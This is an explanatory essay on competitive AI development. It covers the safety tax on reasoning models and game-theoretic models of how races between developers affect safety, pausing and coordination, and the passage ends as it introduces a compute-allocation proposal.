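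Compound growth explains much of the difference. Suppose ordinary investments earn 5 per cent a year and someone puts 1 per cent of the world's capital into unsafe AI. If the unsafe systems are 10 per cent more productive, they earn 5.5 per cent a year and still hold about 1 per cent of the total after ten years. If they are ten times as productive, they earn 50 per cent a year and hold about a quarter by then. Christiano roughly estimated that a tenfold advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe systems by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. A few defectors would then be enough to defeat almost any agreement. If the gap were small, a treaty might be unnecessary. He expected engineers to prefer projects they considered good for humanity, which would put careless projects at a slight disadvantage.

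Christiano concluded that researchers should aim for a good solution rather than a perfect one. Moving safe systems from 10 to 90 per cent of the efficiency of unsafe ones is worth more than moving them from 1 to 10 per cent, because society probably can't manage the gap at either 1 or 10 per cent but has a good chance at 90. Going from 90 to 100 per cent matters less, since society can probably already manage the gap at 90. These thresholds are guesses, and he gives no data for them. His reasoning depends only on the weaker assumption that coordination becomes much harder as the gap widens.

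### What researchers have measured

According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and others first studied the tax in 2021. Recent measurements concern reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that further training on safety examples restored its safety but damaged its reasoning. The researchers compared two sets of safety examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Training on DirectRefusal made the models safer than training on SafeChain did, but it also reduced their accuracy more. After training on DirectRefusal, two models' reasoning accuracy was 15.16 and 14.64 points lower than before safety training.

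Losses of that size would matter to a company that sells reasoning models, but their size depends heavily on the training method. Some researchers freeze the parameters most important for reasoning so that safety training cannot change them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the methods available at the time reduced the loss in general performance but did not quite remove it.

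Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, say that they can. They define the tax as

*T* = max(*J*₀ − *J*₁, 0),

where *J*₀ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training and *J*₁ is its score afterwards. A model that drops from 80 to 68 pays a tax of 12, and a model that improves pays nothing.

Each step of training moves the model's parameters in some direction. Suppose the direction *s* improves safety and the direction *r* improves reasoning. If the two conflict (their inner product *s*·*r* is negative), the method replaces *s* with *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²)*r*. This removes the part of the safety step that points against *r* and keeps the rest. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 2), the corrected step is (0, 2).

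The corrected step is also shorter, about 2 units instead of 2.2, so some of the burden moves from reasoning to safety training. Sun and colleagues limit this by choosing reasoning examples that conflict as little as possible with safety. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the main effect of a small step. For the rest, they rely on experiments with models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They report better safety than earlier methods in these experiments, without any loss of general reasoning.

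If other teams confirm this, it will be good evidence that research can remove one part of the tax. But the definition covers only lost performance, and a developer also spends money and time. The method needs a warm-up training stage and other language models to grade the answers. In a race, the delay may hurt a developer more than losing a few points on a benchmark. Even if the tax is zero today, it may not stay there, because training a model to recognise and refuse malicious requests is much easier than aligning a system more capable than its makers.

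### Whether an unused design is useless

A design may still be useful without an agreement, even though Soares was literally right. Christiano argues that if safe AI is also efficient, it removes the most serious concerns however badly society coordinates. Developers would adopt it for the same reason they adopt any other good technique.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* sees some truth in the view that customers will pay what safety costs as they begin to use AI for more critical work. A bank, for instance, will not want an AI agent that takes money from the wrong account. But the essay objects that markets and institutions adapt slowly, while the technology moves fast. Customers also have much less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers.

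A single developer might be enough if it can hold its lead. It could use the lead to build the safe system and have it running before anyone else catches up, even if safety adds a lot of development time. The roadmap assumes a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead, and Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, assumes a lead of two to nine months. Neither lead is long compared with the delay in Yudkowsky's dialogue. If care adds 50 per cent to development time, a twelve-month lead covers the extra time only when the careless version would take two years or less, and a two-month lead covers it only when that version would take four months or less.

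The leader also has to deal with rivals who arrive later. If the safe design puts its users at little disadvantage, the leader can share it and expect rivals to use it. If the disadvantage is large, the roadmap predicts that rivals who are racing hard will refuse the design, and the leader will then have to stay ahead of them permanently, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even with a responsible leader. Christiano saw better odds if AI improves extremely fast, because a safe system that is ten times less efficient might then need only ten weeks, rather than one, to get beyond competitors' reach. That helps only if no competitor is close behind, and he did not think such fast improvement likely.

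A design may also be of some use before any developer adopts it. Once someone has shown that a safe method exists, governments will find it easier to demand, and companies will find it harder to defend the claim that safety is impossible.

### What an agreement achieves without a design

An agreement to stop or slow AI development does not solve the technical problem of making AI safe. It prevents an accident while it lasts, which matters a good deal to the people alive at the time. When it ends, developers face the same danger unless someone has used the delay to make progress on the technical problem.

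The value of the delay depends on how productive the research is. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in four years without an agreement and in fourteen with one. If researchers have a 5 per cent chance of finding a correct design each year, the agreement raises *p*, the chance that they find one in time, from 19 to 51 per cent. If they have a 1 per cent chance each year, the agreement raises *p* from 4 to 13 per cent.

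In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which *AI 2040 Plan A* introduces, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. During the delay, the largest training centres would have to publish their training methods and alignment techniques, partly to speed up safety research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Greenblatt's estimates give some idea of how much such a plan might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts that risk at 7 per cent with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent with almost no effort. These are one person's judgements, and they do not show how much of the difference comes from the extra time and how much from people taking the danger seriously.

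A badly designed delay could leave the world worse off. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* considered an alternative in which governments freeze AI capabilities but let chip factories keep growing. If the freeze ended after several decades of better and cheaper chips, developers would have far more computing power and could advance much faster, with less time to notice and correct mistakes. The commenter would rather reduce the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones, so that anyone who left the agreement would take as long as possible to catch up.

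MIRI now wants governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand it far better and have good reason to trust that understanding. It admits that regulators may struggle to decide when that point has come. They would have to tell a correct design from an incorrect one, which is as hard for a government as for a developer.

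## How a race lowers the safety each developer chooses

AI developers can take more or less care over everything they do, whereas the scooter firms could choose only a short test or a long one. A model of AI developers therefore has to show how much care each one chooses while its rivals make the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, presents a short model of this kind. Economists and political scientists have since tried other assumptions, and some of the model's conclusions depend heavily on the original assumptions.

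### Trading safety for speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers never finish, so their precautions don't matter.

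The larger µ is, the more ability counts compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom makes up for a lack of ability when µ is 10 but outweighs any difference in ability when µ is 0.1.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The latter is an extreme attitude for a company to take towards a competitor's working product.

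Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what knowledge and resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

To find *s*, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to a rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the cut gains the team ε*es*/µ. The cut also has a cost, because the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs ε/*n*. In a Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

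*es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). This risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as ability becomes more important.

This derivation considers only small changes in safety. A team might still gain from a large one, though an example suggests otherwise. With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formula gives complete safety, and each team has a 50 per cent chance of success. If one team halved its safety, it would win 72 per cent of the time, but its AI would work in only half of those cases, so its chance of success would fall to 36 per cent.

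### What teams know about each other

Teams behave differently when each knows its own capability but not its rivals'. An able team will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to cut corners, whereas a weak team can win only by taking risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1. The most capable team always wins, so the risk is high only if even the best team is weak.

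If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the best team's lead in capability over the second-best. The best team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher *s*, its rival would overtake it. The rival can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*.

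For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a small chance of success to none. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3. The second team could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make its AI certain to cause a disaster. So a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more means no risk.

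Armstrong and colleagues averaged these risks over all the capabilities the teams might have. When teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ is less than *K*, and *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) otherwise. When they know everyone's, and µ is at least *e*, the risk is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

The percentages below are arithmetic from these formulas with µ = 2 and *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues published graphs, not these values.

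| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is harmful in the two-team case because teams that know neither capability already choose complete safety. When both capabilities are known, the leader is less than 1 ahead in three cases out of four, and must then reduce safety to stay in front. In the remaining case it chooses complete safety, as it would have without the information. With five teams the effect is much smaller, because so many rivals make the race dangerous even when no team knows any capabilities.

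Ignorance is always safest in this model, but either of the other two cases can be the riskiest. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, the risk is 33 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 30 per cent if they know everyone's. Public knowledge is much worse when ability matters a great deal. With *e* = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is 8 per cent under private knowledge and 23 per cent under public knowledge. Private knowledge causes much risk only when both teams are weak, which becomes rare as µ grows, whereas public knowledge is still risky when two strong teams are close together.

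Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm caused by true information. They suggested that teams might keep their abilities secret when ability or enmity is high, but noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the slightest lead in score guarantees a win. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered this too extreme, because luck and many separate decisions affect who finishes first. In their version, two teams race, and a team that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 2 and a 99 per cent chance if *m* is 50. The 2013 model is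 the case where *m* is infinite.

At every value of *m*, ignorance was still at least as safe as any kind of knowledge. But public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race was decisive. In an example that Emery and colleagues plotted, with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, this happened only when *m* was above about 6. The two risks start out nearly equal in that example, at about 49.5 per cent each under the 2013 formulas. Where public knowledge starts out much more dangerous, the outcome of the race may have to depend a good deal more on luck before the ranking reverses.

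The reversal happens because public knowledge of capabilities leads teams to cut corners when they are close together and to compete less when they are far apart. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners gives a smaller advantage, and teams that know they are far apart quickly become more careful. A team that knows only its own capability can never rule out a close rival, so it becomes careful more slowly.

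The race to build an atomic bomb illustrates how information about a rival's progress could lead a developer to take more care. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery and colleagues think the United States put development ahead of safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. If it had known that Germany was well behind, it might have been more careful. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

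It isn't clear how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. Emery and colleagues thought it would be more decisive if progress came from adding computing power to known algorithms, because a developer with a small lead could expect to keep it. If researchers still had to discover which algorithms work, luck would matter more.

Emery and colleagues also questioned the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They let the winner's precautions supply a share γ of overall safety and the loser's supply the rest. Their formula gives a safety level of γ in the example with two ignorant teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 and a leader that always wins. If γ is 0.75, the risk rises from zero to 25 per cent. A winning team now gets only three quarters of the benefit of its own precautions. The other quarter would make a rival's AI safer, which the team doesn't value at this level of enmity. Sharing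 responsibility for safety with the loser is also a problem when teams know their own abilities, because the loser is usually the weaker team and weak teams cut the most corners.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the published version of this work, applies the model to states introducing a dangerous military technology. It keeps the two opposite effects of information and concludes that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

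### Whether more rivals mean more risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams always increase the danger when teams know nobody's ability or everybody's, provided there is some danger to begin with, so they thought it would help for teams to merge. But if teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

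Two more recent models differ on the effect of extra rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

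*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that a race is most dangerous with two rivals and that adding more makes everyone more careful. In the paper's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, and the strongest technology is the most likely to win a prize. But if any player exceeds a danger level that nobody knows in advance, all of them suffer a catastrophe.

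Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth π. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any risk of ending human life, which corresponds to a π of zero. He later said he would go ahead if the chance was no more than about three in a million. Polborn thinks it is unrealistic to calculate such a chance so exactly, since an early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated.

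Player *i* chooses a level of looseness *x_i* and, if there is no catastrophe, wins with probability *x_i*^α divided by the sum of all players' *x*^α. The number α measures how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning. If the risk of catastrophe rises in a straight line with the loosest level that anyone chooses, Polborn's formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium, with *N* players, is

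risk = 1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*)/(απ)].

With π = 0.1, each player fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it values winning. If α is 3, the formula gives a risk of 6.7 per cent with two players and 4.5 per cent with five. If α is 30, the risks are 42 and 32 per cent. A single developer would take no risk in this model because it has no competitors.

Extra players help because being slightly more reckless then raises a player's chance of winning by less. With α = 3, a player that loosens its restraints by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points against one rival but by only 0.48 points against four. A catastrophe harms the player just as much however many others share it. The player also loses its chance of winning the prize, which is smaller when there are more rivals, but this effect is small if the prize is worth less than avoiding a catastrophe.

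In the 2013 model, a team's recklessness is dangerous only if that team wins. With two ignorant teams, a team that cuts safety faces the added danger half the time, but with ten teams it does so only a tenth of the time. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ in either case, so cutting safety becomes more attractive as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, by contrast, reckless players endanger themselves even if they lose.

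In the 2026 model, caution competes with speed for scarce resources, whereas in Polborn's 2025 model the only drawback of restraint is lost strength. The 2026 result about a fixed pool concerns changes that keep total resources constant, such as splitting one large laboratory into several small ones. A newcomer that brings its own money and computers also increases the total.

Polborn's assumptions fit better if several developers will have powerful systems at the same time and any of them could cause a catastrophe, while those of Armstrong and colleagues fit better if one developer gets far ahead and the rest stop mattering. The choice between these assumptions affects advice about mergers. By Polborn's reasoning, reducing five developers to two would make matters worse, although reducing two to one would solve the problem. Even his more hopeful result holds only for the safest equilibrium.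 Every player dropping all restraint is always an equilibrium too, because a single player that held back would lose strength without making anyone safer.

### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

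In an example with invented numbers, two firms can each develop AGI. The first to succeed gains 10, but if there is a catastrophe, each loses 100. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one firm develops AGI alone and 22 per cent if both do. A firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead has an expected loss of 20. If it joins in, its expected loss from catastrophe rises to 22, but a 39 per cent chance of gaining 10 reduces its overall expected loss to 18.1. Both firms race, although neither would have lost anything if both had stayed out.

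The scooter firms gained from the short test whatever their rival did. In this example, however, a firm that is sure its rival will stay out does better to stay out too, because going ahead alone has an expected value of −12. There are two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which neither does. Which one they reach depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of investment under uncertainty. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a loss. This happens only if a catastrophe would harm everyone, the winner gets a large prize, and those who come later get little. If followers can do well by copying the leader, as Askell and colleagues thought possible, firms have less reason to race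 at a loss.

Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical market size that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put more into safety as well as speed. A firm may also benefit from credibly committing to move slowly, since its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

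### When developers cannot see each other stop

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and asks why companies with this preference do not stop.

In one model, two firms each improve their technology at a constant pace until they decide to stop for good. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears only when both have stopped. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

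In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each firm immediately sees the other stop, competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it wrongly assumed that its rival's technology would stay where it is. At that upper limit, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and stop too. Information therefore makes this race safer, whereas it made the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues more dangerous. Here the information is about what a rival has done, not how capable it is, and a firm can respond to what it sees.

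Firms find it harder to stop if each learns of the other's decision only after a delay. While the delay lasts, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 50 per cent and cuts its rival's at a rate of 25 per cent. Future profits lose value at a rate of 10 per cent, and a disaster is expected after one unit of time on average. If a unit is a year, and values are multiples of current annual profit, the payoffs are:

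| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both firms race for ever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never finds out | 0.74 |

Each firm would be more than eight times better off if both stopped than if both raced, but stopping is worse for a firm than racing if its rival doesn't notice. Racing for ever is an equilibrium if firms take longer than (λ − α + β)/(*r*α) on average to detect that a rival has stopped, where λ is the rate of disaster, α and β are the effects of progress on a firm's own profits and its rival's, and *r* is the rate at which future profits lose value. In the example this is 0.75/0.05, or 15 years. Few companies could hide a halt for that long, so slow detection would not by itself keep these two firms racing for ever. The formula also implies that a higher rate of disaster makes it easier to stop, because it reduces the value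 of racing.

Shorter detection delays still do some harm. Each firm would like the other to stop first, so both continue past the point where they would stop if they could see each other perfectly. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is roughly the same size as the delay.

Distrust is a more serious problem. Fudenberg and Koh allow for the possibility that a rival will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, their formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop under some conditions. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may stop at once or race for ever. Above 17 per cent, racing for ever becomes steadily less likely as the chance rises. At 50 per cent, two firms that are willing to stop will race for ever at most 4 per cent of the time.

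Quicker detection can even do harm when firms have little trust in each other, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped has more reason to keep going until it knows. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, the firms can agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather wait for proof. If it takes less than seven months, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first won't have to wait long for its rival to respond.

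These percentages come from an example in which the technology is extremely dangerous and both firms know exactly how dangerous it is. In reality, developers disagree about the risk, and one that thinks the risk is low will want to continue even if it trusts its rivals completely. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops cannot restart. If it could, each firm would have another chance later to go ahead without the other.

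*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, so a firm that pauses can later restart. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and danger begins when the better of the two technologies gets ahead of what that research can handle. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if they are slightly beyond this point but race if they are far beyond it, even though the danger is then greater. This is probably because safety research would take too long to catch up. If so, firms that don't pause early will not want to pause at all.

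### When developers wait for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms more cautious than is best for their own profits. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study how two firms decide when to launch a new AI product. Each can launch immediately and learn from experience whether the product is safe, or test it internally and launch later. A firm that launches early keeps more than half the market, because its product improves with use and customers find it inconvenient to switch. The two products may well have the same faults, since most AI products are now built on a few underlying models.

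The danger of an early launch is clearest when internal tests are perfect, so that launching early teaches the firms nothing extra. Suppose, with invented figures, that the products are either both safe or both unsafe, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods. An unsafe one costs $450 million in liability before its maker withdraws it. Firms that launch together share the earnings or the liability equally, but one that launches alone in the first period keeps 80 per cent of the market in the second. The expected profits in millions of dollars are:

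| | B tests first | B launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A 40, B 40 | A 16, B 54 |
| **A launches at once** | A 54, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

As in the scooter race, each firm earns more by launching immediately, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore launch immediately, and each earns $35 million instead of the $40 million it would have earned if both had waited.

Now suppose the tests find nothing, the liability is $700 million and an early launcher keeps only 55 per cent of the market. If two firms launch together, each expects to make $10 million. If only one launches, it expects to lose $16 million, while its rival learns from its experience and expects to make $36 million. Each firm therefore waits for the other to go first, and neither launches. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

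They find that when tests are realistic and the products are similar but not identical, the outcome depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. If the probability is fairly low, competition leads to premature launches. If it is higher, each firm waits for its rival to experiment. If it is higher still, no firm would launch early even without competition. Premature launches become more common when the first-mover advantage is larger or the products are more similar. If one of two similar products is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits to launch a safe product will probably face a working rival that already has most of the customers.

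Too few early launches hurt the firms but not necessarily the public. Part of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people outside the firms, and Choi and colleagues find that if the total harm is large, society is usually better off when both firms wait. Both firms may also launch prematurely just because each expects the other to launch, even though both would have waited if they had expected each other to wait. Many commentators blame this fear of missing out for the boom in AI investment.

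In their model, a company can withdraw a faulty product before it does further damage. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an AI system that people can no longer control. Watching a rival experiment with such a system would not protect a company, because the resulting disaster would harm it too. The company would then have little reason to wait, but might still gain from being first.

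### Which conclusions hold in several models

The most broadly supported conclusion is that races are more dangerous when a small advantage brings a large reward. Armstrong and colleagues represent this by a low µ, Emery and colleagues by a high *m* and Polborn by a high α. In each model, risk generally rises as the reward for cutting corners grows. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a larger market share for the early launcher also makes a premature launch more likely. The models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster, what developers know and how many of them there are, so this result is unlikely to come from one odd assumption.

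In several of the models, developers who fear a catastrophe can still race towards it. Polborn's players race even when they fear it ten times as much as they value winning, and those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues race at an expected loss. A chief executive's sincere worry about AI is therefore poor evidence that the company will take enough care. But developers race only if they have something to gain from beating a particular rival. When *e* is 0 in the 2013 model, no team minds who wins, so every team chooses complete safety.

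The effect of information depends on what developers learn and on how much luck affects the race. The effect of extra rivals depends on whether a losing developer can cause a catastrophe and whether newcomers bring resources. A close race may also not be the most dangerous kind. Emery and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between competitors raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will leave a risky technology alone until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable.

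Nobody has measured µ, *m* or α for AI, and the percentages in all these examples change considerably with the numbers chosen. The models are more useful for working out what to find out about a particular race, such as how much a few months' lead is worth and whether developers would notice if a rival stopped.

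## What safety research and a common rule each achieve in a race

A donor choosing between safety research and coordination needs to know how much each would reduce the danger of the same race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates both in one model. The model covers the takeoff period, a short and dangerous stretch of AI development that begins when AI can do all the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers, which Gan calls labs, race through this period, each hoping to win a commercial prize for leading the market afterwards. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the value of all three.

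### Compute, knowledge and danger

Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. In the baseline, 50 per cent goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. The labs choose only the capability share. Gan fixes the safety share, and customers get the rest.

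Compute doubles every six months regardless of how the labs use it. Capability research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its pace. The research also speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, and by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. At the baseline share, a lab takes about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish.

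Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later stage by e^(−*S*). *S* grows by 0.086 a month in the baseline, so a year of research cuts later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own and the other half has diminishing returns, so a lab that quadruples its safety share learns only 1.5 times as fast.

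Running a model of a given capability carries some risk of catastrophe every month, and training a more capable one carries a risk for each step up in capability. The sum of these risks over the whole period is the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For instance, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent probability.

A lab that slows down knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level, exposed to the danger that remains. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, the value of a month would be negative at every speed, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down. A common rule reduces risk in this model only because safety research continues while the rule is in force.

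### When a lab stops slowing down

Suppose the three labs are level and one considers taking a month longer. Receiving its rewards a month later would reduce their value by 0.25 per cent at an interest rate of 3 per cent a year.

The delay also reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize. In Gan's baseline, a surviving lab is worth a certain amount whether or not it wins, and winning adds three times that amount. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize makes up half of the lab's expected value. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, with κ = 0.075, so a one-month delay lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. This is a twentieth of its one-in-three chance, so the lab loses a twentieth of the prize's half of its expected value, or 2.5 per cent. Altogether, the month's delay reduces the lab's expected value by 2.75 per cent.

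In return, the lab gets a lower risk of catastrophe. But it causes only a third of the total hazard, so its delay removes only a third of what a month's delay by all three labs would remove. The month is worth accepting only if a third of its value is at least 2.75 per cent, which means that its full value has to be at least 8.25 per cent. Gan calls this threshold the hurdle. For *N* labs it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

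where *r* is the monthly interest rate and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs and π = 0.5, its parts are:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the rewards later | *r* | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the hazard that falls on the other labs | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

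Under a common rule, all the labs finish at the same time, so delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. They also take the whole reduction in hazard into account. They benefit from further delay as long as another month reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, which is one thirty-third of the reduction needed to justify another month's delay in a race.

### What a common rule achieves

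Gan gives these results for three labs:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt. It is about one eight-hundredth of the racing share. Takeoff still takes less than four times as long, because by month 69 each lab has nearly 3,000 times the compute it started with.

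The 69-month wait would be best for the labs' own long-term value. Gan leaves out what everyone else would gain from having advanced AI sooner and lose in a catastrophe, so the figure doesn't show how long a government should make the labs wait. A government also might not be able to hold them back for four extra years. If it can manage only one extra year, the best rule lowers the risk to 47 per cent, achieving less than half of the full reduction.

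### What more safety research achieves

One way to represent more safety research is to raise every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. By Gan's formulas, this would cut the risk from 75 to about 46 per cent if the labs kept the same pace. But with greater knowledge, another month of delay removes less danger, while the hurdle stays at 8.25 per cent, so delays that were worthwhile no longer are. The labs therefore speed up, putting all the rest of their compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent.

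Somebody would have to make every lab set aside that 25 per cent, so this is really a common rule about safety. An independent research institute would more plausibly make each month of safety work more productive. Gan calls the amount that a month of work teaches the safety yield, and calculates the probability of catastrophe for several increases in it:

| Increase in safety yield | Labs keep the same pace | Labs race in response | Common rule |
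|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

The racing labs offset between 26 and 34 per cent of each gain. Doubling the yield lowers the risk in an unregulated race to 44 per cent, slightly below the 47 per cent under the best rule if it can last only a year. Coordination reduces risk much more than doubling the yield only if the rule can last for several years. Gan does not estimate what either would cost, so a donor can't use the model to decide which to fund.

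The second column also shows that regulators could preserve the whole benefit of the research with a modest rule that stops the labs from racing harder than before.

Some proposals combine safety research and a common rule more closely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that American regulators might require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for each combination. Gan reports the figures in the first column, and those in the second are calculated from the paper's formulas.

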